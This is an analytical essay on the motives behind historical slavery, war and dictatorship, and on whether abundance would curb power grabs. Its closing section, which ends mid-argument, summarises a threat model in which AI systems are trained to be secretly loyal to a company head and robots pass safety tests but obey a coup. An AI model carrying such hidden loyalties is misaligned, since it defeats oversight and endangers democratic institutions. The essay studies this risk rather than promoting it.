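Leland Donald's *Captives or Slaves?* (1985) uses the account of John Jewitt, an English blacksmith whom the Nuu-chah-nulth of Vancouver Island captured in 1803. Jewitt spent more than two years as a slave of their chief, Maquinna. He made metal goods but also had to fetch wood and water like other slaves. He estimated that Maquinna owned about fifty slaves and other high-ranking men up to twelve. Donald calculates from Jewitt's figures that slaves were at least 15 to 20% of the community. The figures are rough because a professional writer turned Jewitt's journal into a popular adventure story.

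Even with so much fish, people needed workers to clean, dry and smoke the catch before it rotted. Graeber and Wengrow say that the number of workers was the only limit on the catch in the busy season. Nobles would not do such work, and commoners could move to a rival household if a chief pushed them too hard. Graeber and Wengrow conclude that chiefs were short of "controllable labor" and raided their neighbours to get it. This is very close to Domar's account, with salmon in place of land.

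But the shortage was partly the nobles' own doing. A free person who carried wood lost standing, so even a household of able-bodied nobles needed slaves to keep its fires going. Such households also produced far more than they needed to feed themselves. The anthropologist Helen Codere wrote that the Kwakiutl, another people of the coast, never seemed to think they had made enough mats, boxes and blankets. They gave many of these away at potlatches, feasts at which a noble claimed a title and tried to humble his rivals with his generosity. If chiefs wanted slaves to help prepare for potlatches, the demand for labour came largely from competition for rank, so more salmon would not have satisfied it.

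Salmon were more plentiful for some people than for others. The historian Maxine Berg summarises a Nuu-chah-nulth account of people who decided they needed a salmon river, visited their neighbours to find out who had the best one, and attacked its owners. They killed the chiefs, took slaves, and divided the river and the ceremonial rights among those who had killed the previous holders. The attack gave them fish, labour and rank, so we can't tell which they wanted most.

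The peoples of northwestern California give a better comparison. They also fished for salmon, and Graeber and Wengrow consider them as skilled at it as their northern neighbours, but most of these peoples kept no slaves. Among the Yurok, the winners of a battle had to pay compensation for everyone they had killed, which made raiding expensive. Graeber and Wengrow think these Californians knew about slavery and deliberately rejected it. Their main evidence is a story the Chetco people of Oregon told, in which conquerors enslave a peaceful people and become too fat and lazy to catch the slaves when they run away.

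A single story recorded by a nineteenth-century traveller is weak evidence for a decision that people may have made centuries earlier. The Californians also had fewer kinds of fish and relied more on acorns. Archaeologists have suggested that this protected them from raiders, because stored acorns need hours of preparation, while dried fish is ready to eat. Graeber and Wengrow reply that northern raiders mainly wanted captives and could carry little fish home in a canoe. Whatever the reason, the Californians' example makes it unlikely that plentiful salmon was enough to cause slavery.

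### Labour or honour

In a 1997 book, Donald argued that slaves on the Northwest Coast mattered for their labour, as valuable items of exchange, and in the region's famous ceremonies, according to the University of California Press's summary. He was disputing the view of many early anthropologists that the slaves had little economic importance and that chiefs kept them mainly for prestige.

Owners sometimes gave slaves away at these ceremonies, or killed them. In a review of *Aboriginal Slavery on the Northwest Coast of North America*, the historian Christon Archer reports Donald's claim that owners killed slaves at funerals, for whale hunts and when they built new houses. Giving a slave away could still be a sort of investment, since the guest would owe something in return, but killing one ended the slave's labour and left no guest in debt. Owners who wanted only labour would have had little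 reason to kill a healthy worker.

But killing a slave may have impressed people because it showed that the owner could do without a valuable worker. Owners could therefore want slaves for both labour and prestige, and the more useful slaves were, the more prestige an owner could gain by killing one. Some killings may also have had a religious purpose, such as sending a servant to accompany a dead chief. None of these motives requires anyone to have enjoyed the slave's suffering.

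Archer accepts that the coast had slaves, but he doubts much of the rest. Donald had low confidence in some of his own numbers, and Archer thinks he trusted European fur traders too readily. Donald repeated a tale that Maquinna fattened and ate children, which most historians reject. Some contemporaries called one of the traders who spread it "Liar Meares". Epidemics and the fur trade had also disrupted these societies by the nineteenth century, when much of the slave trade took place, so the killings may have been rarer or more common earlier.

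The sociologist Orlando Patterson included dishonour in his definition of slavery. His *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), which compares slavery across the world, defines it as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". Natal alienation means that a slave loses every recognised claim of birth, including claims on parents and children, so a master can sell a slave's children even if she loves them. Commentary's *The Unfree* lists the loss of honour as the last of Patterson's three elements, after force and natal alienation.

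Patterson thought masters gained honour from what slaves lost. He used this to explain how slaveholders in the American South could prize freedom. *Un-Peculiar Institution*, in First Things, quotes him as saying that those who constrain others are best placed to know "what joy it is to possess what they deny". Honour that depends on somebody else's dishonour is a positional good, so making other goods plentiful would not satisfy owners who want it.

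On the Northwest Coast, the rule that only title-holders could own slaves fits Patterson's account, but chiefs may also have wanted to keep a valuable asset for themselves. The Tupinambá of Brazil are a clearer case of slavery without much economic purpose. According to The New York Review of Books, which draws on Patterson, the Tupinambá spared their slaves heavy labour and eventually killed and ate them in a ceremony. Owners had little to gain economically from feeding captives who did little work, so they must have wanted something else. That may have been honour, or revenge on an enemy people. The evidence comes largely from early European visitors, who had reason to make the Tupinambá sound savage.

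### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. He treated it as his own property and never visited. People who worry about what a ruler with advanced AI would do sometimes cite him, because his rule there was brutal even though he was already rich. Historians' accounts show that much of the brutality was a way to get rubber.

In the 1890s manufacturers needed rubber for tyres, and wild rubber vines grew in the Congo's forests. The people who lived there had land of their own and little reason to spend weeks tapping vines for low pay, as Nieboer and Domar would have predicted. Leopold's state and the companies he licensed forced them to. Adam Hochschild reports in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) that one company, ABIR, usually demanded three to four kilos of dried rubber from each man every fortnight. Its agents earned a commission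 on what they collected. Guards held women hostage until their husbands met the quota, and flogged or shot people who fell short.

The quotas help explain the severed hands for which the Congo became notorious. Officers worried that soldiers were wasting cartridges on hunting, so they often required a hand for every cartridge used. Soldiers who had missed, or had gone hunting anyway, sometimes cut hands off living people to make up the number.

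ABIR's agents killed workers even though labour was scarce. They had not bought the villagers and stayed for only a few years, so they lost little if a district was empty ten years later. The historian Robert Harms found that the company exhausted the vines in its territory. As the nearest vines died, men had to walk further to meet the same quota, and the company needed more force to make them go.

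Necessity is a poor excuse for ABIR's use of force, though. Hochschild says that in 1897 the company spent 1.35 francs on each kilo of rubber, including shipping, and sold it in Antwerp for as much as 8 or 10. At 8 francs, it could have tripled its costs and still made almost 4 francs a kilo. It could probably have paid people much more and used less force, but its profits would have been lower.

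Getting rich did not make Leopold gentler either. He was short of money in the early 1890s and had borrowed heavily from the Belgian state, but later in the decade the Congo began to make him a fortune. The Congo's rubber exports still rose from less than 250 tons in 1893 to about 6,000 tons in 1901, though the demands should have eased if he had wanted only to recover his money. He spent much of the profit on palaces, monuments and property, and kept trying to get territory on the upper Nile. Jean Stengers, a Belgian historian of the colony, thought Leopold sincerely wanted to enrich and beautify Belgium. Whether he wanted glory for himself or for his country, his wants seem to have had no limit. There is little sign that he enjoyed the suffering in the Congo, but he was not willing to give up much money to reduce it.

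Rubber is a weaker explanation for the behaviour of some of the men who worked for him. Hochschild describes an officer named Léon Rom who, according to a visitor, surrounded the flower bed in front of his house with 21 human heads after a military expedition. Rom may have meant to frighten the local people, but since he used the heads to decorate his garden, he probably didn't regard killing as an unpleasant part of his job.

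The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (2007) used Leopold to show how much a ruler's conduct depends on who can remove him. In Belgium the king needed a minister's signature for official acts, and parliament passed the laws. During his reign many more Belgian men gained the vote, and parliament limited child labour. In the Congo he ruled by decree and depended on a few officials and investors, who wanted profits. He ruled both countries at the same time, so his character alone can't explain why he treated Belgians so much better.

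The two countries also differed in ways other than accountability. Many Europeans thought Africans mattered less than Europeans, and few Belgians could see what was happening thousands of miles away. After an international campaign, Belgium took the Congo from Leopold in 1908, and the worst of the rubber terror ended. But the vines were running out and Asian plantations were about to make wild rubber unprofitable, so this may support Bueno de Mesquita less than it seems to. The Belgian authorities, who answered to voters in Belgium, also continued to use forced labour in the Congo, where the Congolese had no vote.

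We also can't tell from the comparison what Leopold wanted. He may have treated Belgians well because he cared about them, or because they could stop him from mistreating them. Only the second explanation suggests that he would have exploited Belgians if he had held the same power over them.

### Debt and cruelty in late Russian serfdom

By the nineteenth century, debt gave many Russian landowners a reason to demand more from their serfs. The historian Jerome Blum reported that landowners had mortgaged about two thirds of their serfs by 1859, two years before the tsar abolished serfdom. An owner who owed interest to the bank might require more days of work or a larger cash payment. But Blum also described nobles borrowing to live in a style that matched their rank, so some of the pressure on serfs came from rivalry between their owners. To show that debt itself made owners harsher, we would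 have to compare mortgaged estates with similar estates without debt.

Much of the routine violence was used to make serfs work. Steven Hoch studied the records of Petrovskoe, a large estate in Tambov province, and found that about four in five adult men were flogged at least once over two years in the 1820s. The usual offences were theft and poor work. Hoch also found that these serfs ate fairly well, which makes sense if the owner saw them as workers to feed and control.

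In 1768 the authorities found Darya Saltykova, a rich widow who lived near Moscow, guilty of killing 38 serfs, most of them women and girls. She often attacked them because she disliked how they had cleaned a floor or washed clothes. Debt cannot explain the killings, which lost her valuable workers and achieved nothing that a mild punishment would not have. Her serfs had complained for years, but officials sided with her until two of the serfs got a petition to Catherine the Great. Other owners could rely on the same protection, so the small number of such convictions is weak evidence that this cruelty was rare.

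Owning serfs also gave landowners status. Domar noticed that Russian novels seldom mention how much land a landowner has but often give the number of "souls", or male serfs, he owns. In Pushkin, one landowner has seventy and a prince has three thousand. Domar thought this habit had outlasted the labour shortage that caused it. The richest families trained serfs as actors and musicians for private theatres, work that might impress guests but did not increase the harvest.

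### If machines make human labour unnecessary

Domar worked out when an owner who cares only about profit would free his slaves and hire free workers instead. The free workers' extra output has to exceed their extra cost:

free worker's output − slave's output > free worker's wage − slave's upkeep

Suppose a free worker produces 120 and costs 100, while a slave produces 90 and costs 40. The free worker produces 30 more but costs 60 more, so the owner keeps his slaves, even though free labour would be better for the country.

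Domar noted that new technology can make bondage more or less profitable. The cotton gin, which separated cotton fibres from the seeds, made American slavery much more profitable because planters could sell far more cotton but still needed people to pick it. A machine that does only part of a job can make the remaining workers more valuable. If a machine does the whole job for less than it costs to feed a slave, an owner who wants only the work has no reason to keep slaves. Salmon-processing machines would have met a chief's need for labour, and synthetic rubber would have met ABIR's.

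If owners no longer had this reason for bondage, the people in bondage might not benefit much. An owner who no longer needed them could free them and keep the land, leaving them with nowhere to farm and no wages.

Domar suggested that owners might also keep slaves for prestige after slavery had stopped paying, as "a relic from the times when slavery was profitable". Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960 as tractors and cars spread, but rich people still buy racehorses. Someone who wanted to be surrounded by servants could likewise keep a few hundred after machines had replaced millions of workers.

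If slaveholding brought prestige mainly because slaves were expensive and useful, that prestige might fade once anyone could own a better machine. Patterson's theory is less reassuring. It holds that masters gain honour by taking it from their slaves, and a machine has no honour to take. But other people have to grant the master that honour, and they can refuse. Northwest Coast nobles admired a man who had others to carry his wood, while Californian chiefs made a point of carrying their own.

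## What wars and dictatorships were fought and run for

Slave owners rarely wrote down why they wanted slaves, but governments that start wars usually give reasons at length. Political scientists have used these stated reasons, and historians' judgments of them, to count how often rulers fought for wealth, safety or rank.

### Motives for wars since 1648

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow made one such count for his book *Why Nations Fight* (2010). As he explained in *The Past and Future of War*, an article on the same data, he looked at wars between states since 1648 that killed at least 1,000 people and involved a great, rising or dominant power. He found 94, and used historians' accounts and sometimes original documents to decide who had started each one and why.

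| Motive | What Lebow counted | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Raising a state's rank among other states | 62 | 58% |
| Security | Protecting territory, independence or the regime | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | Usually retaking land lost in an earlier war | 11 | 10% |
| Interest | Gaining wealth | 8 | 7% |
| Other | Domestic politics, colonial rebellions and Hitler's wars of aggression | 7 | 7% |

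The shares are of 107 motives, not 94 wars, because some wars had more than one motive. Coker's (2011) review *Why Nations Fight by Richard Ned Lebow* describes standing as a primary or at least secondary motive in the 62 wars, so it wasn't necessarily the main cause of all of them.

Lebow's main categories resemble Hobbes's three causes of quarrel, and the one closest to Hobbes's motive of gain is the weakest. Rank also mattered to the people under the ruler. Nobles who wanted to win honour in battle put pressure on Louis XIV of France, who admitted in his memoirs, "I have officers whom I do not need."

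Most of the wars for wealth took place in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Rulers then believed that the world's wealth was fixed and that one country could get richer only if another got poorer. Lebow thinks this motive declined once governments came to see trade as good for both sides. Countries also became richer over the same period, so we can't tell from his data whether the change in wealth or the change in belief mattered more. Lebow (2025), in the *Introduction* to *Why Nations Still Fight*, similarly could identify an economic motive in very few of 88 uses of force since 1945.

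The count covers only the states that started wars. The states they attacked mostly fought for safety, so 18% understates the part security played in war.

Reviewing Lebow's *Why Nations Fight* in a US Air Force journal, Moody called the analysis subjective and was unconvinced that Lebow could find out from secondary sources why people had gone to war centuries before. Lebow already believed that standing was the main cause of war when he started, and he classified the cases himself. He says he tried to correct for this by favouring other motives wherever he could. For the First World War, for example, he gave security and standing equal weight although he thought standing mattered more.

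Lebow would have to have made such errors in a large share of his cases for wealth to come first. If 20 of the 62 cases he attributes to standing were really wars for wealth, wealth would account for 28 of the 107 motives, or 26%, and standing would still account for 39%.

The desire for status is hard to separate from other motives because status can be useful. Other countries may give way to a respected state in a trade dispute, or hesitate to attack it. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, think it largely futile to debate whether leaders want status for itself or for what it brings. Even a leader who gives up money or safety to defend the country's honour may be trying to build a reputation that will protect the country later.

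### What the wars were about

Another approach is to record what each side was fighting over, but not why they wanted it. Kalevi Holsti did this for 177 wars and armed interventions in *Peace and War* (1991). He found that territory and the claims of royal families were the main issues in the late seventeenth century. In the eighteenth, commerce and navigation became important alongside territory. National unification and independence mattered more in the nineteenth. After 1945, wars were fought about equally often over territory, national liberation, and who should govern a country or by what ideology.

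Holsti's list makes material goods look more important than Lebow's does, because land is a material good. But rulers can want land for its harvests, its defensive position or the glory of taking it. Frederick the Great of Prussia seized the rich province of Silesia from Austria in 1740, and admitted in a letter that the thought of seeing his name in newspapers and history books had tempted him. This would count as a war over territory under Holsti's method and a war for standing under Lebow's, and both classifications would be correct.

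Recording issues also requires judgment. Holsti listed Austria among the combatants in the Crimean War, which it never joined, and counted Germany's takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1938–39 as a war. In *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, Vasquez and Henehan (2001) found that disputes over territory were more likely to lead to war than disputes over policy or regimes. But the term "territorial" can cover very different disputes. *What They Fight For*, which classifies them more finely, includes rival claims to a province, arguments over fishing rights, and cases of soldiers chasing rebels across a border.

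### Fear of bad years in small societies

Wars between small societies without a state might be more closely tied to food, since a failed harvest can kill people who have nowhere to buy grain. *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War* (Ember and Ember, 1992) tested this using anthropologists' descriptions of societies around the world. A history of unpredictable natural disasters, such as droughts and plagues of pests, strongly predicted more war. Societies that went short of food in most years did not fight more once the researchers accounted for disasters. Teaching children to distrust others also predicted war, but less strongly.

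Ember and Ember suggest that people go to war to take resources from their enemies before the next disaster comes. They attribute most war to fear of nature and to a fear of other people that partly results from it.

Suppose a village needs 60 sacks of grain a year. It harvests 100 sacks in nine years out of ten and 30 in the other. Its average harvest is 93 sacks, far more than it needs, but every villager knows that a year will come when the harvest is only half of what they need. Taking a neighbour's land would provide some insurance. So would a good granary, because saving a little over three sacks in each good year would cover the shortage. If fear of disaster causes these wars, reliable storage and trade should prevent them better than a larger average harvest would.

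Later work in eastern Africa supports part of this. Ember compared about 40 cultures there for a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, and again found that those with resource problems generally fought wars more often. It was less clear whether resource problems also led people to take more land, animals and captives, or to commit more atrocities. The results were mostly opposite in societies with and without a state. Societies with a state were more likely to commit atrocities, so fear of hunger probably doesn't fully explain their cruelty.

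These are correlations, and war can also cause shortages by keeping people away from their fields. But war can't cause a drought, so natural disasters are better evidence than hunger that scarcity leads to war.

### Killing among chimpanzees

Chimpanzees also kill members of neighbouring groups, and primatologists disagree about whether scarcity is the reason. In 2014 Michael Wilson and colleagues combined records from 18 chimpanzee communities, some of which researchers had watched for decades. They counted 152 killings. Observers had seen 58 of them and inferred or suspected the rest from bodies, injuries and disappearances. About two thirds of the killings were between communities. Nearly all the attackers were male, and they typically outnumbered the victim eight to one.

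The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argues that people caused much of the deadly violence among chimpanzees by disturbing them or making food scarcer. At Gombe in Tanzania, researchers attracted chimpanzees with bananas in the 1960s and then cut the supply sharply. The community split, and between 1974 and 1977 males from one part killed the males of the other. Ferguson (2018) counted 27 killings of adults and adolescents by other groups across 18 research sites. Fifteen came from two conflicts, at Gombe and at Ngogo in Uganda, which together lasted nine years. In the other 417 years of observation there were 12, or about one every 35 years.

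Wilson's team tested the idea and found that killing was no more common where people had fed the chimpanzees or disturbed them more. Communities with more males or higher population density killed more. The chimpanzees at Ngogo killed often, although nobody had ever fed them and their forest was fairly undisturbed. There were no killings at Bossou in Guinea, where people disturbed the chimpanzees heavily, but that community was small and had no neighbours to fight. Ferguson objects that broad ratings of disturbance miss what happened at each site. His criticism is fair, but it would be more persuasive if he could predict which kinds of disturbance lead to killing.

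The chimpanzees at Ngogo have enough food to support an unusually large community, and they still gained from expanding. Over ten years they killed at least 21 neighbours, and in 2009 they enlarged their territory by about 22%. Brian Wood and colleagues reported in 2025 that the community's females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after it. The share of infants who died before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%. This is one community, and other things may have changed at the same time, but the difference is large.

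Territory therefore probably explains why chimpanzees evolved to kill neighbours. But the eight-to-one advantage suggests that chimpanzees attack when a rival can't fight back, rather than when they are hungry. A surplus of fruit never lasts long for chimpanzees, because their population grows to match it. People in rich countries, by contrast, have few children, so they could stay rich per person.

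### Hitler's demand for living space

Lebow put Hitler's wars of aggression under "other" because he thought German interests could not explain them. But Hitler justified them by scarcity. He said Germany could not feed its growing population from its own soil and needed *Lebensraum*, or living space, in eastern Europe.

The fear of hunger came from experience. During the First World War, the Allies blockaded Germany, and several hundred thousand civilians died of hunger and related diseases. The blockade continued for months after the fighting stopped. The historian Adam Tooze argued in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that we should take Nazi worries about land seriously. More than nine million Germans still worked in farming in the early 1930s, many of them on plots too small to provide a decent living.

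But the economic argument that Hitler built on this fear was mostly wrong. In *Mein Kampf* he wrote that Germany was gaining nearly 900,000 people a year. That had been true before the First World War, but by the mid-1920s births exceeded deaths by only about half a million. He accepted that better farming could raise harvests, but thought they would soon reach a limit and that rising wants would use up the gain. German wheat fields now yield more than three times as much per hectare as they did then. After 1945, West Germany had much less land than Hitler had started with and took in about eight million refugees, yet it fed its people better than he had.

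Germany could also buy food. Hitler told his military chiefs in 1937 that this was too risky, because Britain controlled the sea routes. That objection didn't apply to grain that came overland. Under agreements from 1939 onwards, the Soviet Union delivered about 1.5 million tonnes of grain, continuing until the night Germany invaded in June 1941. Hitler could reasonably have feared depending on Stalin, but Germany needed Soviet grain so badly partly because its own war had led to a new blockade.

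German officials decided who would go hungry according to their racial beliefs. In May 1941 they planned to take food from Soviet cities for the army and for Germany, and expected tens of millions of people to starve or flee. The historian Timothy Snyder estimates that the occupiers starved about 4.2 million Soviet citizens, including prisoners of war. Even a real shortage of grain would not explain why the planners put German bread rations above Ukrainian lives.

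Food explains the murder of the Jews least well. The historian Christian Gerlach argues that worries about food helped speed up the killing in occupied Poland in 1942. However, the Nazis also killed Jews whose labour they badly needed. In November 1943 they shot about 42,000 Jewish workers at camps near Lublin in two days. They did so partly because Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS, feared uprisings after prisoners had revolted elsewhere, but the prisoners were a danger to him mainly because he was already having Jews murdered.

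Hitler probably would have kept pursuing conquest even if Germany had had enough to eat. In *Mein Kampf* he claimed that mankind had grown great through struggle and would perish in eternal peace. In a second book, dictated in 1928 but never published by him, he complained that Germans now compared their standard of living with that of Americans. A country that wants to live as well as the richest one will feel short of something even when its people have enough food.

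### Why belief in scarcity can outlast scarcity

A German who was twenty during the worst winter of the blockade was only forty-four when Germany invaded the Soviet Union. On Inglehart's theory, twenty years of eating well might not have removed that person's fear of hunger.

People who act on a mistaken fear of scarcity may also never find out that it was mistaken. A government that conquers farmland because it expects trade to fail never learns whether it could have gone on buying food. Its preparations can even cause the shortage it feared, if it cuts imports and builds up its army and its alarmed neighbours eventually blockade it.

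Fear of scarcity can leave habits that last even longer. The Embers argued that societies at war train their sons to be aggressive so that they will fight bravely, and that this leads to more murder and assault. Sons raised this way would still be aggressive after several good harvests.

People who want something else can also benefit from claiming scarcity. A leader who wants glory will recruit more people if he tells them their children will starve, and he may come to believe it himself, so such a claim is weak evidence of what he wants. Hitler, for example, claimed that Germany needed more land to feed itself, but he invaded the Soviet Union while it was selling Germany grain.

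### How people died under Stalin and Mao

Joseph Stalin and Mao Zedong were responsible for more deaths among their own people than almost any other rulers. Historians have estimated the numbers from censuses, local records and, for the Soviet Union, secret police files that became available around 1991. The Chinese figures are much less certain.

| Cause of death | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Soviet famine, 1931–34 | 5.5 to 8.7 million |
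| Executions in Stalin's Great Terror, 1937–38 | About 680,000 on record |
| Soviet labour camps and colonies, 1930–53 | About 1.6 to 1.8 million on record |
| Soviet deportation and internal exile | Roughly 1 million |
| Chinese land reform and executions of "counter-revolutionaries", to 1953 | Roughly 2 million |
| Famine during Mao's Great Leap Forward, 1958–62 | 15 to 45 million, often put at about 30 million |
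| China's Cultural Revolution, 1966–76 | 1.1 to 1.6 million |

On the middle estimates, famine caused about two thirds of the deaths under Stalin and nine tenths of those under Mao. The Chinese share would be somewhat lower if deaths in labour camps could be reliably counted. Explaining most of the deaths therefore means explaining why both governments kept taking grain from people who were starving.

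Stalin wanted grain to feed the growing cities and to pay for foreign machinery. The Soviet Union exported about 1.7 million tonnes in 1932, enough to feed 8.5 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each. In this sense he let peasants die to get scarce goods, but he wanted factories and weapons for the state and had plenty to eat himself. In 1931 he told industrial managers that the country was fifty to a hundred years behind its rivals and had to catch up in ten years or be crushed. This fear had some basis, since Germany invaded ten years later.

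Stalin's need for grain doesn't explain everything he did. In January 1933 he ordered the police to prevent starving peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food. This brought in no grain, but it kept workers on the farms and stopped news of the famine from spreading. The previous August he had written to a colleague that they might lose Ukraine. Anne Applebaum argued in *Red Famine* (2017) that he used hunger to break Ukrainian resistance, while R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft concluded in *The Years of Hunger* (2004) that he had not set out to cause a famine. The economists Andrei Markevich, Natalya Naumenko and Nancy Qian (2021) found that more people died in districts with a larger share of Ukrainians, in Russia as well as in Ukraine, and that poor harvests could not account for this. This supports Applebaum's view that Ukrainians were treated worse, though it can't show whether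 Stalin wanted them to die or cared less if they did.

China produced enough food in 1959 to keep everyone alive. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) found that more people died in the regions that grew more food per person. They explain this by the way the government set grain levies based on expected harvests and didn't reduce them enough when harvests fell short. Suppose each person needs 60 units of grain, and the government expects harvests of 120 per person in one region and 100 in another, so it sets levies of 60 and 40. Both harvests are then a fifth smaller than expected, at 96 and 80, but the government collects the full levies. People in the more productive region are left with 36 units and those in the other with 40. Everyone is starving, although the average harvest of 88 was well above what people needed.

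Local officials made this worse by reporting huge harvests that did not exist, because they feared punishment for failing. At first Mao may have believed them. But in the summer of 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him about the problems. Mao treated the letter as an attack, dismissed Peng and began a campaign against people who shared his doubts. Officials went back to demanding grain, and most of the deaths came afterwards. Mao seems to have been protecting his position and his pride, since a ruler who only wanted a productive country would have welcomed the warning.

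There is little good evidence that Mao enjoyed the famine. The historian Frank Dikötter quotes him as saying in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Anthony Garnaut replied that Mao was talking about cutting the number of industrial projects and meant "people" as a metaphor. Even on Dikötter's reading, the remark shows indifference more than pleasure. Cruelty was more direct in the villages, where Dikötter estimates that officials and militia beat or tortured at least 2.5 million people to death. Much of this was punishment for stealing food or working too slowly, so it also helped enforce the levies.

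The Great Terror fits fear of rivals best. Stalin had killed most of his old party opponents by 1938, but the great majority of the victims were ordinary people. An order of July 1937 gave each region a quota of former rich peasants and other suspects. The first quotas added up to about 76,000 people to be shot. Other orders targeted Poles, Germans and other minorities. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk thinks Stalin wanted to remove anyone who might help an enemy in the coming war. Vyacheslav Molotov, who had been Stalin's prime minister, gave the same reason decades later, though he had taken part in the killing and had a motive to excuse it.

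Fear of this kind can grow with each act of repression. A ruler who has a thousand people shot gives their families and friends a reason to want him dead, so he has more people to fear. More goods could not have satisfied Stalin, and neither could more power, since he already had nearly all the power in the Soviet Union.

Some people in Stalin's circle enjoyed his victims' suffering, or at least found it funny. According to the defector Alexander Orlov, one of Stalin's bodyguards entertained him by imitating his former rival Grigory Zinoviev begging for his life on the way to his execution, and Stalin laughed until he cried. Orlov was not there, so the story may be false. If it is true, Stalin enjoyed a rival's humiliation, but he would have had Zinoviev shot anyway. He sent most of his victims to their deaths by signing lists of names, and did not watch them die.

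### Ideology

Goods and fear explain much of what these rulers did, but they don't explain why Stalin forced peasants onto collective farms. He could have bought more grain by paying more for it. The historian Stephen Kotkin concludes that Soviet leaders really were communists. He emphasises that they talked in private much as they did in public, and in their secret papers they still wrote about class enemies and building socialism. People who had invented their beliefs to impress others would probably have dropped them among themselves.

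An ideology here means a set of beliefs about how society ought to be organised and who stands in the way. Someone who kills for one may expect no material gain and take no pleasure in the killing. He may even want power only as a means, and gladly hand it to anyone who could bring about the same society. This motive is close to the one behind the moral violence that Fiske and Rai describe, but it can lead to violence on a much larger scale. A father who beats his son for disobedience can stop when the boy obeys, whereas a government that wants to abolish a class has to act against millions of people and may count their grandchildren as members.

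None of the three views fully explains what wars and dictatorships were fought and run for. The view that people seek power to get scarce goods comes closest when the ideology promises plenty, as communism does. The view that rank matters fits Nazism better, since Hitler wanted Germans to rule over other peoples. But believers also make sacrifices that neither goods nor rank can explain. For example, some of the communists Stalin condemned went to their deaths still loyal to the party.

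Ideology also determines whom people fear and what they think they lack. Stalin saw prosperous peasants as dangerous because, under his theory, a class of small owners would bring back capitalism. Lebow's categories leave this out. He reasonably counts the early wars of Europe's monarchies against revolutionary France as wars for security, but the threat the kings feared was largely an idea about who should rule.

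Sincere belief is hard to separate from love of power, because a ruler can easily persuade himself that only he can save the cause. Mao let other leaders repair the economy after the famine, and it recovered. In the Cultural Revolution he turned on them, accusing them of leading China back to capitalism. One of them, the head of state Liu Shaoqi, died in custody in 1969 after brutal treatment. Mao may have believed the accusation, but the purge also removed the people who had shown that the country could do better without his policies.

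An ideologue's response to plenty would depend on his beliefs. Someone who wants to abolish private farming because he thinks it keeps people poor would have no reason to do so once everyone was rich, but someone who thinks that certain people pollute the nation by living in it would have as much reason to act as before.

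## Whether abundance would weaken the motive to seize power with AI

Stalin needed police to make arrests and clerks to type the lists of names, and Mao needed officials to collect the grain. Any of these people could have refused, warned a victim or joined a rival, though few did. A ruler whose orders went to obedient machines would not face these risks. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize control of an established democracy.

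Abundance might give people less reason to seize power with AI, but AI would also make it easier to succeed. Which effect is larger depends partly on why people want power.

### How AI could replace accomplices

Davidson and colleagues assume AI much more advanced than any that existed when they wrote. It would surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers and labourers.

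With such AI, a head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with systems that obey only him. Strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' work. Once in control, he could also replace the people who had helped him.

The head of an AI company might take power more quietly. He could order his company's AI to train its successor to be secretly loyal to him, and that successor would train the next one the same way. Eventually the army might buy robots that passed every safety test but would obey him in a coup.

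A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimate how many copies the largest AI company could run by 2030:

copies = the company's computing power ÷ computing power per copy

They estimate the company's computing power at about 10²³ operations per second. If AI became as efficient as the human brain, each copy would need between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the company could run between a million and 10 billion copies. This range is very wide, but even a million is far more than the 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, a comparison that *Extreme power concentration* uses.

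A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people must know about a coup in advance, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If only five people need to know, the chance rises to about 90%. This advantage is the same whether the plotters want money, safety or power for its own sake.

All of this is a forecast. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armies may refuse to give up human control of their weapons. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power if they could.

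### When a coup has little left to offer

A reader of *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argued that abundance would make coups less tempting. If there is enough to make everyone fairly rich, people would have nearly everything they want for themselves, so they would be less inclined to gamble on getting more.

To see how this works, we can rate a would-be dictator's possible futures from 0 to 1. A failed coup gives him 0, and absolute power gives him 1. If his life without a coup is worth s, he should try only when:

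chance of success > s

Suppose a failed coup is worth 0 to a potential coup leader and a successful one is worth 1. If his ordinary life is worth 0.6, he should attempt a coup only if it is more than 60% likely to succeed. If abundance raises that value to 0.99, the coup has to be more than 99% likely to succeed.

AI could cancel this effect by improving the odds of a successful coup. A man who values his ordinary life at 0.6 would not attempt a coup with a 13% chance of success, but he would attempt one with a 90% chance. Abundance would then stop him only if it raised that value above 0.9.

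Abundance may also have the least effect on the people most likely to plot a coup. Davidson and colleagues think these are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Most of these people already have all the food and housing they can use, so making both cheap for everyone would change their lives very little. Abundance would do more to discourage a poorly paid soldier from joining a coup for the money, but AI might make his help unnecessary.

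The same reader pointed out that Norway grew rich from oil without becoming much more authoritarian. He expected it to remain a democracy and share the money even if oil grew to 95% of its economy. As he admitted, this is a single case, and oil has never provided close to that share. Norway has also continued to need its people to work and pay taxes, and a country where AI did nearly everything might not.

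### Fear of what rivals will do

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion replied that factions would still fear destruction. He argued that AI would make popular revolts less of a threat to rulers and make rivals easier to eliminate. He expected identity disputes to become more common and turn into matters of survival. He gave no examples because he thought they would be too political for the forum, so it is hard to judge how likely this is.

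As in the security dilemma, fear can undo the effect of abundance. Suppose that if our would-be dictator waits, there is a chance q that a rival seizes power and destroys him. He should then try when:

chance of success > s × (1 − q)

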